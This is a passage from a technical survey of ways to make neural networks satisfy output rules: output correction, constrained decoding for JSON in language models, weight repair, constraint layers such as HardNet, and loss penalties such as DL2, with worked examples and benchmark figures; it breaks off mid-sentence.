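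The extra time ranged from 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu to 0.82 milliseconds for ResNet-50, an image network with about 24 million weights. A network with about one million weights needed an extra 0.77 milliseconds on the same images, so the size of the network hardly affects the delay, and the number of classes affects it more. These delays are short, but prediction took up to 8 times as long for the tiny ACAS Xu networks, 6 times for ResNet-50 and 12 times for the smaller image network.

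The worst case is much slower, because the alternatives multiply across properties. Ten properties with four alternatives each can produce about a million combinations. In tests with random rules, the layer tended to find a workable alternative early, so adding rules had little effect on running time. Leino and colleagues also tried training with the layer in place, as is done with constraint layers, but a simple attempt brought no clear benefit.

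### Constrained decoding in language models

The most widely used form of output correction today acts on the output of language models. To produce each token of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one. Software that receives the text often needs it in an exact format, such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. A JSON schema specifies which fields the text must contain and the type of each field's value.

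Constrained decoding enforces such a format during sampling. A parser, a program that analyses text according to a grammar, tracks what the model has written. Before the model samples each token, the parser works out which tokens can still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero (masking), and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If the schema calls for a whole number, for example, the model cannot write a letter there. The property applies to every prompt, so there is no input condition to check.

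*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six such systems on thousands of real schemas. The table compares a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with and without Guidance, the open-source system that did best overall. A schema counts as a success if the model's single output for it was valid.

| Schemas | Model alone | With Guidance, all schemas | With Guidance, accepted schemas only |
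|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 96% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 87% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 69% |
| Kubernetes (server configuration) | 56% | 91% | 92% |

The figures fall short of 100 percent even though masking is supposed to guarantee validity. Some schemas use features that a system does not support. Geng and colleagues also stopped each run after 40 seconds, and a text cut off halfway is invalid even if every token so far was permitted. Some systems enforce less than the schema demands, so the guarantee depends on the program that computes the mask. In the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar let invalid text through in 38 categories and Guidance in one. OpenAI's service instead rejected 91 percent of the largest GitHub schemas, and its output complied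 with all the schemas it accepted.

Training alone has since brought larger models close to full compliance. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and asked for a JSON answer that matched the schema. The best model on this measure, GPT-5.4, produced valid output 99.3 percent of the time. That may be enough for occasional use, but a service that handles a million requests a day would still get about 7,000 invalid answers, which is a good reason to keep a mask.

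Speed depends on the implementation. With a model of 8 billion weights, Geng and colleagues measured 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints, 27 to 30 with llama.cpp, 30 to 47 with Outlines and 6 to 9 with Guidance. Outlines also needed several seconds to prepare each schema. When the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of a required field, Guidance inserts it without running the model.

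### Whether masking makes answers worse

Several earlier studies found that language models reason less well under format constraints. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask itself is rarely to blame. Fix the prompt and the reasoning that precedes the answer. Let $p(Y)$ be the probability that the model then writes the correct answer $Y$, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability that it gives to permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to $Y$. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by $Z_t$, so

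$$p_{\text{masked}}(Y)=\frac{p(Y)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}\;\ge\;p(Y),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The only requirement is that the grammar permits $Y$.

The proof does not cover a mask that also restricts the reasoning, or a prompt that asks for a different format, both of which can affect accuracy. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, models had to join the last letters of several names. They reasoned freely, and a second step extracted the answer with or without a mask. Masking raised the accuracy of all six models compared, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B went from 86.8 to 89.9 percent. When the same model had to put its reasoning inside a JSON field, it averaged 77 percent, with very large differences between runs. Geng and colleagues also found small gains from masking on three reasoning tasks, including a rise from 80.1 to 83.8 percent with Guidance on school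 mathematics problems.

However, *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constrained decoding helped weaker models, but that the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a large model, fell from 92.5 to 35.0 percent. The constrained runs used far fewer tokens in total (556 against 1,078 on the simplest task), which suggests that the prompts also differed. If so, the drop can't be attributed to constrained decoding alone. Even so, switching on a structured-output option may change more than the output's format.

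### How masking distorts the model's choices

The inequality above compares masking with unconstrained generation. A stricter standard is the model's own distribution restricted to valid texts, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Masking does not generally produce this distribution, because it removes tokens that cannot lead to a valid text but does not account for how likely the remaining tokens are to lead to one.

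*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A grammar permits 17 strings of five binary digits, namely 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to all 32 five-digit binary strings. Restricted to valid strings, it should produce each with probability 1/17. Under masking, however, the first digit is 0 half the time, since both digits are permitted, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore gets probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 gets 1/32.

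This also shows that the two findings are compatible. The mask makes no valid string less likely, as Nguyen and colleagues proved, but 16 of the 17 are only about half as likely as they should be.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the exact remedy. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely after the text $s$, ends up with a valid result. The correct probability of the next token $v$ is

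$$p(v\mid s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)} .$$

In the example, $h$ is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a 0, and 1 after a 1. The formula gives a first digit of 0 the correct probability, $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{16}\div\tfrac{17}{32}=\tfrac{1}{17}$. For real models, nobody can compute $h$ exactly, since it sums over every possible continuation.

The distortion can add up over a long text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that each step adds more distortion when the model gives less probability to the permitted tokens. The mask changes almost nothing if the model would write in the required format anyway, but the text can end up strange if the mask constantly rules out the tokens the model rates most likely.

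One way to avoid the distortion is to let the model generate text without the mask and discard invalid results. This gives exactly the right distribution but can take very long. In an example from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 samples were valid. Özgü and colleagues instead estimate $h$ from the parser's current state and the candidate token, using a small model trained on 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar. On average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of difference) between the output distribution and the correct one was four to five times smaller than with masking, and the method took at most 1.25 times as long. It only reweights tokens that the mask already permits, so the format is still guaranteed. Another option is to train the model with the mask active, as in *GrammarRL* (2026).

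### What a corrector cannot do

A corrector has to decide whether each input meets the rule's condition. This is trivial when the condition is a range for each of five numbers, but no exact test exists for conditions such as "the picture shows a child" or "the request is dangerous". For these, the designer would need a second classifier, and each of its mistakes would leave a violation uncorrected or spoil a good answer.

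Relational properties are also hard to enforce by correcting outputs, because a single output is not enough to detect a violation. The corrector would have to run the network on other inputs and then correct all the answers consistently. Francobaldi lists a method, FETA, that does some of this for fairness. It searches for a counterexample around each incoming input and adjusts the output accordingly, so every prediction includes a search.

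An output can match the schema and still contain wrong values. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, models almost always matched the schema, but the best of them got only 83.0 percent of the individual values right on ordinary text, 67.2 percent on scanned documents and 23.7 percent on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, with "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American". Their company's own model ranks sixth of the 21. A mask would not fix such errors, because a wrong name in the right field is valid JSON. The mask may even make them harder to notice, since a program downstream will accept the record.

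Finally, the guarantee holds only while the corrector stays attached. Anyone who runs the weights without the last layer or the mask gets the original network with all its violations. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, good engineering can keep the corrector attached. Once the developer publishes the weights, others can run them without it.

### Repairing the weights

Weight repair is a search for the smallest change to a trained network's weights that makes the network follow the rule on a given set of inputs where it currently breaks it.

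Suppose a network with a single neuron computes $f(x)=w\max(0,x)$, with $w=1$, and its output must be at most 9 whenever $x$ is between 8 and 10. The network breaks this rule for every $x$ above 9 in this range. The rule requires $8w\le 9$ at $x=8$ and $10w\le 9$ at $x=10$, so the smallest repair lowers $w$ to 0.9. Because $f$ is a straight line between 8 and 10, checking these two endpoints proves the rule for all the inputs between them.

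In a deeper network, the trouble is that a change to an early layer can switch later ReLU neurons on or off, so the output no longer changes in proportion to the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur solved this in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The other carries the actual values, and the repair changes one of its layers. If $\Delta$ is the list of changes to that layer's weights, the new output is

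$$f'(x)=f(x)+J(x)\,\Delta,$$

where $J(x)$ is a matrix that depends only on the original network. A linear output condition at a chosen input is then a linear condition on $\Delta$, and linear programming either finds the smallest repair or proves that no change to that layer will work.

The same idea extends from points to regions. The ReLU neurons divide a region of inputs into pieces on which the network is linear, and the repair does not move these pieces because the first copy stays the same. If a linear output condition holds at every corner of a piece, it holds throughout the piece, so a finite list of corners covers infinitely many inputs. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network and the dimension of the region. Rules with an "or" also require a choice before linear programming can begin. For the head-on encounter, the designer would have to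 choose which advisory should overtake "clear of conflict" on each piece.

The later methods Francobaldi lists include 3M-DNN (2022), which guarantees the repair only at individual points, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can also cover the region around a point. Neither method guarantees the repair for inputs outside the chosen set.

A repair can damage outputs outside that set. In the one-neuron example, it changes the output for an input of 5 from 5 to 4.5, although the rule doesn't apply to that input. Output correction would have left that output unchanged. Leino and colleagues also object that weight repair in general can lower accuracy on inputs the rule does not concern. It relies on heuristics to limit this loss, whereas they have a theorem for their own layer. Keeping $\Delta$ small helps, but a small change to the weights can still alter many outputs.

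In return, the designer gets a network that needs no separate corrector. The designer can share its weights with the guarantee included, although with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method other users have to run both copies. The guarantee lasts until someone trains the network further, because ordinary gradient descent isn't constrained to preserve it. The designer has to repair the network again after such training or any change to the rule.

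## The case for building the property into the last layer

A constraint layer produces only compliant outputs, whatever the network's weights are, so its guarantee holds before training, throughout it and after any later retraining. The designer doesn't need to search for counterexamples, because none can exist. Output correction gives the same guarantee, but the network trains without the corrector and so never adapts to it. With a constraint layer, the loss is computed on the corrected output, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve that output.

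Simple constraint layers are common. If a dose must lie between 2 and 10 milligrams, the last layer can compute $2+8\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1. No value of $z$ gives a dose outside the range. Conditions that link several outputs, or that change with the input, are harder to build into the layer.

### A formula for linear conditions

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula for linear conditions of the form

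$$b^l(x)\le A(x)\,y\le b^u(x).$$

Each row of the matrix $A(x)$ holds the coefficients of one condition, and either bound can be infinite. Let $y$ be the raw output, which comes from the ordinary layers below. The layer first computes how far each row is out of range:

$$r=\max(0,\;b^l-Ay)-\max(0,\;Ay-b^u).$$

An entry of $r$ is positive if the row's value is too low, negative if it is too high, and zero if it complies. The layer now needs a shift $s$ with $As=r$, which moves each violated row exactly to its bound and leaves the other rows where they are. The shortest such shift is a combination of the rows, $s=A^\top\lambda$. Substituting this into $As=r$ gives $\lambda=(AA^\top)^{-1}r$, so the corrected output is

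$$y'=y+A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}r.$$

The inverse exists only if the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Each row can have a lower and an upper bound, which allows up to $2n$ inequalities for $n$ outputs.

Suppose two outputs must satisfy $y_1+y_2\le 1$ and the raw output is (1.0, 0.6). The total is 1.6, which exceeds the limit by 0.6, so $r=-0.6$. With $A=(1,1)$, $AA^\top=2$, so each output shifts by $-0.6/2=-0.3$ and the layer returns (0.7, 0.3).

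For a single condition, this is the same projection that output correction uses. With several conditions, the result need not be the nearest compliant point, because the layer holds every satisfied row at its current value. For example, if we add the condition $y_2\le 0.8$, which the raw output already meets, the layer keeps $y_2$ at 0.6 and takes the whole reduction from $y_1$. The result is (0.4, 0.6), although (0.7, 0.3) also complies and is closer to the raw output.

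Nearly parallel conditions make this much worse. If the second condition is instead $y_1+1.01y_2\le 5$, the raw output gives 1.606, well below the limit. The layer still holds that value at 1.606 while it lowers the total to 1, and the only point that does both is (−59.6, 60.6). Training may steer the raw outputs away from such corrections, but a designer should check for nearly parallel conditions beforehand.

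### What the network can still learn

Universal approximation theorems address whether a network with this layer can still learn its task. They state that sufficiently large networks of some kind can come as close as desired to every function in a given class. Min and Azizan prove that their layer preserves this ability. If plain networks can approximate every function in a class, networks with the layer can approximate every compliant function in that class. The theorem has four conditions:

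- The inputs come from a closed and bounded set.
- $A(x)$ varies continuously with $x$.
- The rows of $A(x)$ are linearly independent for every $x$.
- For every $x$, at least one output satisfies all the conditions.

The proof compares the error before and after correction. Let $f^*$ be a compliant target, $f$ the raw network and $f'$ the corrected one. Because the target complies, the raw output can break a condition only to the extent that it differs from the target. This leads to

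$$\lVert f^*-f'\rVert\le\big(1+2\lVert A^+\rVert\,\lVert A\rVert\big)\lVert f^*-f\rVert,\qquad A^+=A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

The first two conditions keep the factor in brackets below a fixed number for all inputs, so the corrected error goes to zero whenever the raw error does. The factor is 3 for $y_1+y_2\le 1$ and about 800 for the nearly parallel pair. Min and Azizan show that the factor is 1 for exact projection onto a convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points), so correction never increases the error if the target satisfies the property.

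The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The earlier *Universal Approximation Under Constraints Is Possible with Transformers* (2021) also covers non-convex sets, but for a network with random outputs. Each output lies in the permitted set, and only the average of the outputs approximates the target.

In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained a network to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. It met all the constraints and reached an average objective of −14.10, compared with −14.28 for a conventional solver (lower is better). It took 6.7 milliseconds, while the solver took 1,182. Training took 1,344 seconds, compared with 78 for a plain network.

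### From an implication to a condition that depends on the input

To express the property "if $Q(x)$, then $c\cdot y\le d$" in this form, the designer keeps the row $c$ for every input and switches the bound:

$$b^u(x)=\begin{cases}d & \text{if } Q(x) \text{ holds,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The layer then changes nothing for inputs that don't meet the condition. The approximation theorem still applies because it requires $A(x)$, but not the bounds, to be continuous.

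The output can also jump at the border of the region where the property applies. Suppose patients under 40 kilograms may receive at most 5 milligrams, and the raw network outputs 6.2 milligrams for everyone close to that weight. The layer returns 5 for a patient of 39.9 kilograms and 6.2 for one of 40.1. The jump equals the amount by which the raw network violates the limit at the border. If the correct dose is within the limit and changes continuously across the border, this violation can't exceed the raw network's error there, so the jump shrinks as the network improves. Training examples just outside the border help reduce that error, since the layer doesn't change their outputs and the loss acts on them directly.

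Jumps can be a problem for a motor or a steering system. A designer can remove them by relaxing the bound gradually, for example by letting the limit rise by 1 milligram per kilogram above 40 kilograms. The dose then rises smoothly from 5 to 6.2 milligrams between 40 and 41.2 kilograms, but the layer also restricts doses for some patients whom the property doesn't cover.

Min and Azizan tested switched conditions on a function of one input between −2 and 2. The range has four parts, each with its own upper or lower limit on the output. Just left of −1, for instance, the output must stay above a curve that reaches zero at −1, and just right of −1 it must be at most zero. They trained on 50 points, first only from the middle of the range (−1.2 to 1.2) and then from all of it. The table includes a network whose loss penalizes violations, and DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations by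 taking gradient steps on the output.

| Method | Error, middle data | Largest violation, middle data | Error, full data | Largest violation, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

When part of the range had no data, the limits gave the network information about the function there, and HardNet's mean squared error over the whole range was less than a tenth of the plain network's. With data everywhere, the limits added little, and HardNet's error was slightly higher than the others'. HardNet's compliance with the limits did not depend on the data in either case.

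### More conditions than outputs

The conditions $y_1+y_2\le1$, $y_1\ge0$ and $y_2\ge0$ form a triangle. They need three rows for two outputs, which HardNet's formula can't handle. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove this limit as follows:

1. If the raw output complies, return it.
2. Otherwise, take every subset of the conditions that is no larger than the number of outputs. For each one, find the nearest point at which all its conditions hold with equality.
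3. Discard the points that break any of the other conditions.
4. Return the remaining point that is closest to the raw output.

For the triangle and a raw output of (1.3, 0.1), the nearest point on the line $y_1+y_2=1$ is (1.1, −0.1), which violates $y_2\ge0$. The best remaining candidate is the corner (1, 0). At least one candidate always satisfies all the constraints, because every non-empty region with linear borders has a corner, edge or larger face that such a subset defines and whose points all satisfy them.

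When a subset leaves some freedom, as an edge does, a second trained network can move the candidate along it, so training can find a point that works better for the task than the nearest point.

The difficulty is the number of subsets, which is 616,665 for 20 conditions on 10 outputs. A lighter version tries only single conditions and the largest subsets, but that still leaves 184,776.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a universal approximation theorem that holds for any number of conditions. The theorem requires the bounds to be continuous in $x$, so it doesn't cover an implication that starts to apply abruptly as $x$ changes. Compliance is still guaranteed in that case, because the argument for it treats each input separately.

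The main test against a conventional solver used problems with five variables, five inequalities and three equations. CAffNet satisfied all the constraints and reached an average objective of −0.343, compared with −0.349 for the solver. It took 1.3 seconds to solve 1,000 problems, while the solver took 25.7 seconds. The lighter version of CAffNet got the same result in 0.7 seconds. HardNet took under 2 milliseconds but broke almost every equation, which is unsurprising because eight constraints on five outputs violate its assumptions.

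### Curved conditions

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the approach to non-linear conditions $b^l\le c(y)\le b^u$. Near any point, a smooth curve is almost straight, so the layer replaces each condition by its linear approximation, corrects the output, and repeats. With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $c$ at the current output $y_k$, and $r$ now for the violation counted as positive when $c$ is too high, each step is

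$$y_{k+1}=y_k-J^\top(JJ^\top+\varepsilon I)^{-1}r(y_k).$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ dampens the step and makes the inverse exist for any number of conditions. It also lets satisfied rows move a little, since holding them exactly in place can stop the output from reaching a curved region.

Suppose the output must satisfy $y_1^2+y_2^2\le1$ and starts at (1.0, 0.6), where the sum of squares is 1.36. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the first step lowers the sum to 1.040 and the second to 1.003. The violation shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the guarantee holds only to within a tolerance.

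Even that guarantee depends on assumptions. Goertzen and colleagues prove that $V=\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step if the conditions change at a bounded rate, the gradient of $V$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, that gradient is large whenever the violation is large, and $\varepsilon$ exceeds $L/2$. The third assumption can fail for obstacles. At the exact centre of an elliptical obstacle, the derivatives of its condition are zero, and the condition therefore does not move the output.

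Their experiment tests ten-step plans for a wheeled robot that has to get around such an obstacle. Each plan has 50 variables and must satisfy 30 equations of motion and 50 inequalities, and the layer corrects it 500 times. Over 100 starting positions, the plans' objective values were on average 1.4 percent higher than a conventional solver's, and 18 percent higher in the worst case. The average increase was 13.6 percent for DC3 and 24.8 percent for a penalty method. The largest remaining violation was 0.058 for the equations of motion and 0.006 for the obstacle constraint, which has a limit of 1.

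These violations were small in the experiment, but the theorem does not imply that they would be. The experiment used $\varepsilon=0.3$, whereas the theorem would require $\varepsilon$ to be greater than 1, because the equation linking the robot's successive headings alone makes $L$ at least 2.

### Rules with an "or"

The ACAS Xu rule requires at least one of four advisories to score higher than "clear of conflict". The outputs where a given advisory does so form a polyhedron (a region with linear borders), and the rule allows any output in the union of the four. Such a union is usually not convex, so neither HardNet's formula nor CAffNet applies.

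*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) adds a second network that estimates the distance from the raw output to each polyhedron. The layer leaves a compliant output unchanged. Otherwise, it excludes any polyhedron that is empty for the current input, picks the one with the smallest estimated distance, and projects the output onto it. If the second network is badly trained, the layer may pick a distant polyhedron, but the output still complies because every polyhedron contains only compliant outputs. The method assumes only that at least one polyhedron is non-empty for each input.

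Switching between polyhedra can make the output jump. This helps the network meet a rule such as "at most −1 or at least 1", which a continuous network can satisfy only by keeping all its outputs on one side of the gap.

Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on an object that moves along a line, with a network controlling its acceleration. The object's next position and speed had to lie in a union of two polyhedra, and the network had to imitate a simple control formula as closely as this constraint allowed. An unconstrained network imitated the formula almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.000008, but many of its actions violated the constraint. Retraining it with an earlier repair method fixed the violations but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet satisfied the constraint from the start and reached a loss of 0.3.

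In a harder version, a separate trained network defined the safe region, which consisted of 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra. All 3,000 simulated runs stayed safe when a verifier had confirmed the region. With an unconfirmed region, 0.67 percent of runs broke a safety limit because the region was wrong. Chung and Kousik have so far tested the method only on such low-dimensional systems, and every correction requires solving a small optimisation problem.

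### Class hierarchies and monotone networks

Some properties can be guaranteed by a simpler layer designed for them. In a class hierarchy, for example, a picture classified as a dog must also be classified as an animal. C-HMCNN, a 2020 method by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, sets each class's score to the highest raw score among that class and all its subclasses, so "animal" can never score lower than "dog".

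With an ordinary loss, however, this layer can cause training to raise the score of a class that is not in the picture. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the raw scores are 0.2 for "animal", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The corrected score for "animal" is 0.3 and comes from "dog", so raising it means raising the "dog" score. The usual cross-entropy loss pushes the "animal" score up with a strength of 1/0.3, or 3.3, and the "dog" score down with a strength of 1/0.7, or 1.4. On balance, training raises the score for "dog". C-HMCNN avoids this by changing the loss. For a class that is present in the picture, the new loss uses only the raw scores of that class and of its subclasses that are also present.

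Monotonicity relates the outputs for different inputs, so a layer that processes one output at a time can't enforce it. The usual solution is to restrict the weights. If a network receives a machine's age with a minus sign and all the weights between that input and the output are non-negative, a higher age can never produce a longer estimate of remaining life, so there is no need to compare pairs of machines. But such a ReLU network can only represent convex functions of age, so it can't learn that a machine's remaining life falls slowly at first and quickly later.

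*Constrained Machine Learning Through Hyperspherical Representation* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) lists several more flexible designs, including lattices, which are tables of trained values with interpolation between them. If the values never increase along the age axis, the interpolated estimates never increase with age either.

For other relational properties, a designer could give the layer both inputs at once. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) does this for a program that estimates the hidden state of a physical system. Two copies of the program must converge when they receive similar measurements, and the layer makes each pair of outputs comply. But the output for one input can then depend on the other input in the pair, while the finished program receives only one input. Bae, Roh and Choi therefore train an ordinary network to match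 the paired outputs. The guarantee is exact for the paired system, but for the actual program it weakens by the largest remaining mismatch.

### Does training with the layer beat adding it afterwards?

The main argument for a constraint layer over output correction is that the weights adapt to it. In one important case, this adaptation gains nothing. Suppose the loss is squared error, the layer projects exactly onto a convex set, and a plain network is flexible enough to learn $m(x)$, the average label for each input. For any output $z$,

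$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-y\rVert^2=\lVert z-m(x)\rVert^2+\text{a constant},$$

so the best compliant output is the projection of $m(x)$. A plain network with the projection added after training already returns exactly that.

Any advantage must come from a departure from this case. The loss may weigh the outputs differently. For example, suppose the condition is $y_1+y_2\le1$, the label is (1.0, 0.6), and squared errors in $y_1$ count nine times as much as those in $y_2$. A plain network learns (1.0, 0.6), and projection turns this into (0.7, 0.3), with a loss of 0.90. A network trained with the layer can learn to return (0.94, 0.06), with a loss of 0.32. The network may also be too small, or the data too scarce, for it to learn $m(x)$. In control, each output affects the next input, so a correction now can leave the system in a bad position later.

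In the most direct experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to drive a robot past three obstacles. When they added their layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. When the layer was active during training, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision. They give no figures for this comparison, and it covers only one task.

A control experiment by Min and Azizan supports the same conclusion. They started from a controller designed without regard to obstacles. Correcting its actions at each step gave an average cost of 948. Training a network on top of the same controller, with the HardNet layer active, lowered the cost to 519. Neither version broke a safety condition. Part of this gain may come from training itself, because the original controller was never trained on that cost. They did not test adding the HardNet layer to a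 network already trained without it.

Results for ordinary prediction are mixed. Signorelli and Lombardi represent outputs in a way that can only describe compliant ones. They fix a compliant point as the origin, and the network predicts a direction and a fraction between 0 and 1. The output lies that fraction of the way from the origin to the border of the permitted region in that direction. If the region is a circle of radius 10 around the origin, the direction (1, 0) and the fraction 0.5 give the point (5, 0).

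On artificial data with 768 outputs and only 500 training examples, this method had a mean squared error of 0.010, against 0.050 for a plain network with projection added afterwards. On real hourly time series, where consecutive forecasts could differ only by a limited amount, the errors were 0.130 and 0.124 respectively. That difference is far smaller than the variation between series, about 0.05. The two methods differ in representation as well as in when the constraint takes effect, so either difference may explain the gain on the artificial data.

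Leino and colleagues found no clear benefit from training with their self-correcting layer in place. Goertzen and colleagues argue for active training but do not test it against the alternative. The evidence is therefore best for control, where theory also predicts the largest gain, and weak for prediction with squared error.

### When the layer blocks the gradient

Training with the layer can also get stuck. Under the same condition $y_1+y_2\le1$, suppose the layer corrects the raw output (1.0, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3), and the label is (0.4, 0.4), inside the permitted region. Raising or lowering both raw outputs by the same small amount leaves the corrected output unchanged, because the layer brings the total back to 1. Gradient descent can therefore only move the corrected output along the border, and it stops at (0.5, 0.5), the border point nearest to the label.

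With a single output and a single limit, an example whose raw output breaks the limit contributes no gradient. If the raw dose is 12, the limit is 10 and the label is 7, a small change to the raw dose leaves the corrected dose at 10, so the loss does not change.

Min and Azizan showed the problem with a small network that had two outputs and one training example. At a low learning rate (the size of each step), training stalled before the output reached the label. The output reached the label when they added a second example or made the steps ten times larger. In normal training, other examples in the batch usually change the weights enough for training to resume on the stuck examples.

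They also propose a warm start, in which the network first trains without the layer but with a penalty for violations, so that most raw outputs comply before the layer becomes active. In the experiment with 100 variables, the warm start lasted for the first 100 passes over the data.

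## The case for penalising violations in the loss function

A penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows with the size of a violation, so gradient descent reduces violations and prediction errors together. Almost any logical rule can be written as such a term. The designer can use any architecture, and, as with data editing, the rule does not slow the finished network. Relational properties, which are hard for correctors and constraint layers to handle, are easy to penalise because the loss can compare outputs from several runs of the network. A network trained with a penalty is also more likely to pass a verifier.

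Rules can sometimes replace labels. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) trained a network to estimate the distance from one node of a small graph to every other node, without showing it any correct distances. The loss contained only logical facts about distances, such as that the starting node is at distance 0 and that the distances of linked nodes differ by at most 1. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct answers and 0.668 for always guessing 1.

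### Turning a rule into a number

A differentiable logic is a recipe for translating logical formulas into losses. DL2, the system that Fischer and colleagues built, uses these translations:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| $a$ is at most $b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | loss of $A$ + loss of $B$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | loss of $A$ × loss of $B$ |

"If $A$ then $B$" becomes "not $A$, or $B$", and "not" moves inwards until it only reverses comparisons. A strict inequality adds a fixed amount to the loss when its two sides are equal. The loss at a given point is zero exactly when the rule holds there, because a sum of non-negative numbers, used for "and", is zero only if every term is zero, and a product, used for "or", is zero only if at least one factor is zero.

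Suppose the rule is "score 0 is at most score 1 or at most score 2", and the network returns the scores (2.0, 1.5, 0.5). Score 0 is too high by 0.5 for the first comparison and by 1.5 for the second, so the loss is

$$\max(0,\,2.0-1.5)\times\max(0,\,2.0-0.5)=0.5\times1.5=0.75 .$$

The derivatives of this loss are 2.0 for score 0, −1.5 for score 1 and −0.5 for score 2. Training therefore lowers score 0 and raises the other two, with score 1 pushed up three times as much as score 2 because it is closer to score 0. If the scores could move freely, a step of size 0.1 would give (1.8, 1.65, 0.55), and a second step would make score 1 the highest.

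The head-on ACAS Xu rule has four alternatives, so its loss is a product of four gaps. This can make the penalty very weak near compliance. If "clear of conflict", the forbidden advisory, leads every other advisory by 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 and its derivative with respect to each gap is 0.001, so training can almost stop while the forbidden advisory still ranks first.

### Searching for the worst violation

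A penalty computed only at the training inputs would leave the same gaps as data editing. Training therefore also has to look for violations elsewhere in the region that the input condition describes. This leads to a min-max objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]+\lambda\max_{x':\,Q(x')}V(f(x';\theta))\Big\}.$$

Here $V$ is the loss for the output condition, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. For a local property, each training example has its own region, and the objective averages the worst violations over the examples. One round of training works as follows:

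1. Pick a random point in the region.
2. Hold the weights fixed and move the point a little in the direction that increases $V$.
3. If the point has left the region, project it back onto the region (for a box, by clipping each number).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often from several starting points, and keep the point with the largest $V$.
5. Change the weights by one gradient step that lowers both the prediction loss and $V$ at that point.

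The search in steps 1 to 4 is projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack. It never leaves the region, so the loss doesn't need to include the input condition.

With DL2, a search that starts at a compliant point has no direction to follow, because $V$ is zero there and usually nearby too. Fischer and colleagues therefore minimise the loss of the negated rule instead. If the scores are (1.0, 1.5, 0.5), the rule above holds, but its negation, "score 0 exceeds both others", has a loss of 0.5. Lowering that loss moves the search towards inputs where score 0 reaches score 1.

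For a relational property, the search varies two inputs at once. Fischer and colleagues required the distance between two outputs to stay below a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the share of test cases that met this rule rose from 0 to 99.55 percent, while accuracy fell only from 92.11 to 92.05 percent. With the same rule, accuracy fell further on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, from 92.8 to 81.1 percent.

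### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose the data favour a dose of 12 milligrams, with a loss of $(z-12)^2$ for a dose $z$, and the limit is 10. If we add the penalty $\lambda\max(0,z-10)$, the best dose is $12-\lambda/2$ for weights $\lambda$ up to 4 and exactly 10 for larger weights. A weight of 2 leaves the dose at 11, which is still over the limit. In a real network, nobody knows the threshold in advance, and a weight that is too large can outweigh the prediction loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan found in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) that the weight was hard to tune and strongly affected the results.

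Dual ascent adjusts the weight during training. After every few steps on the network, it applies the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda+\rho V),$$

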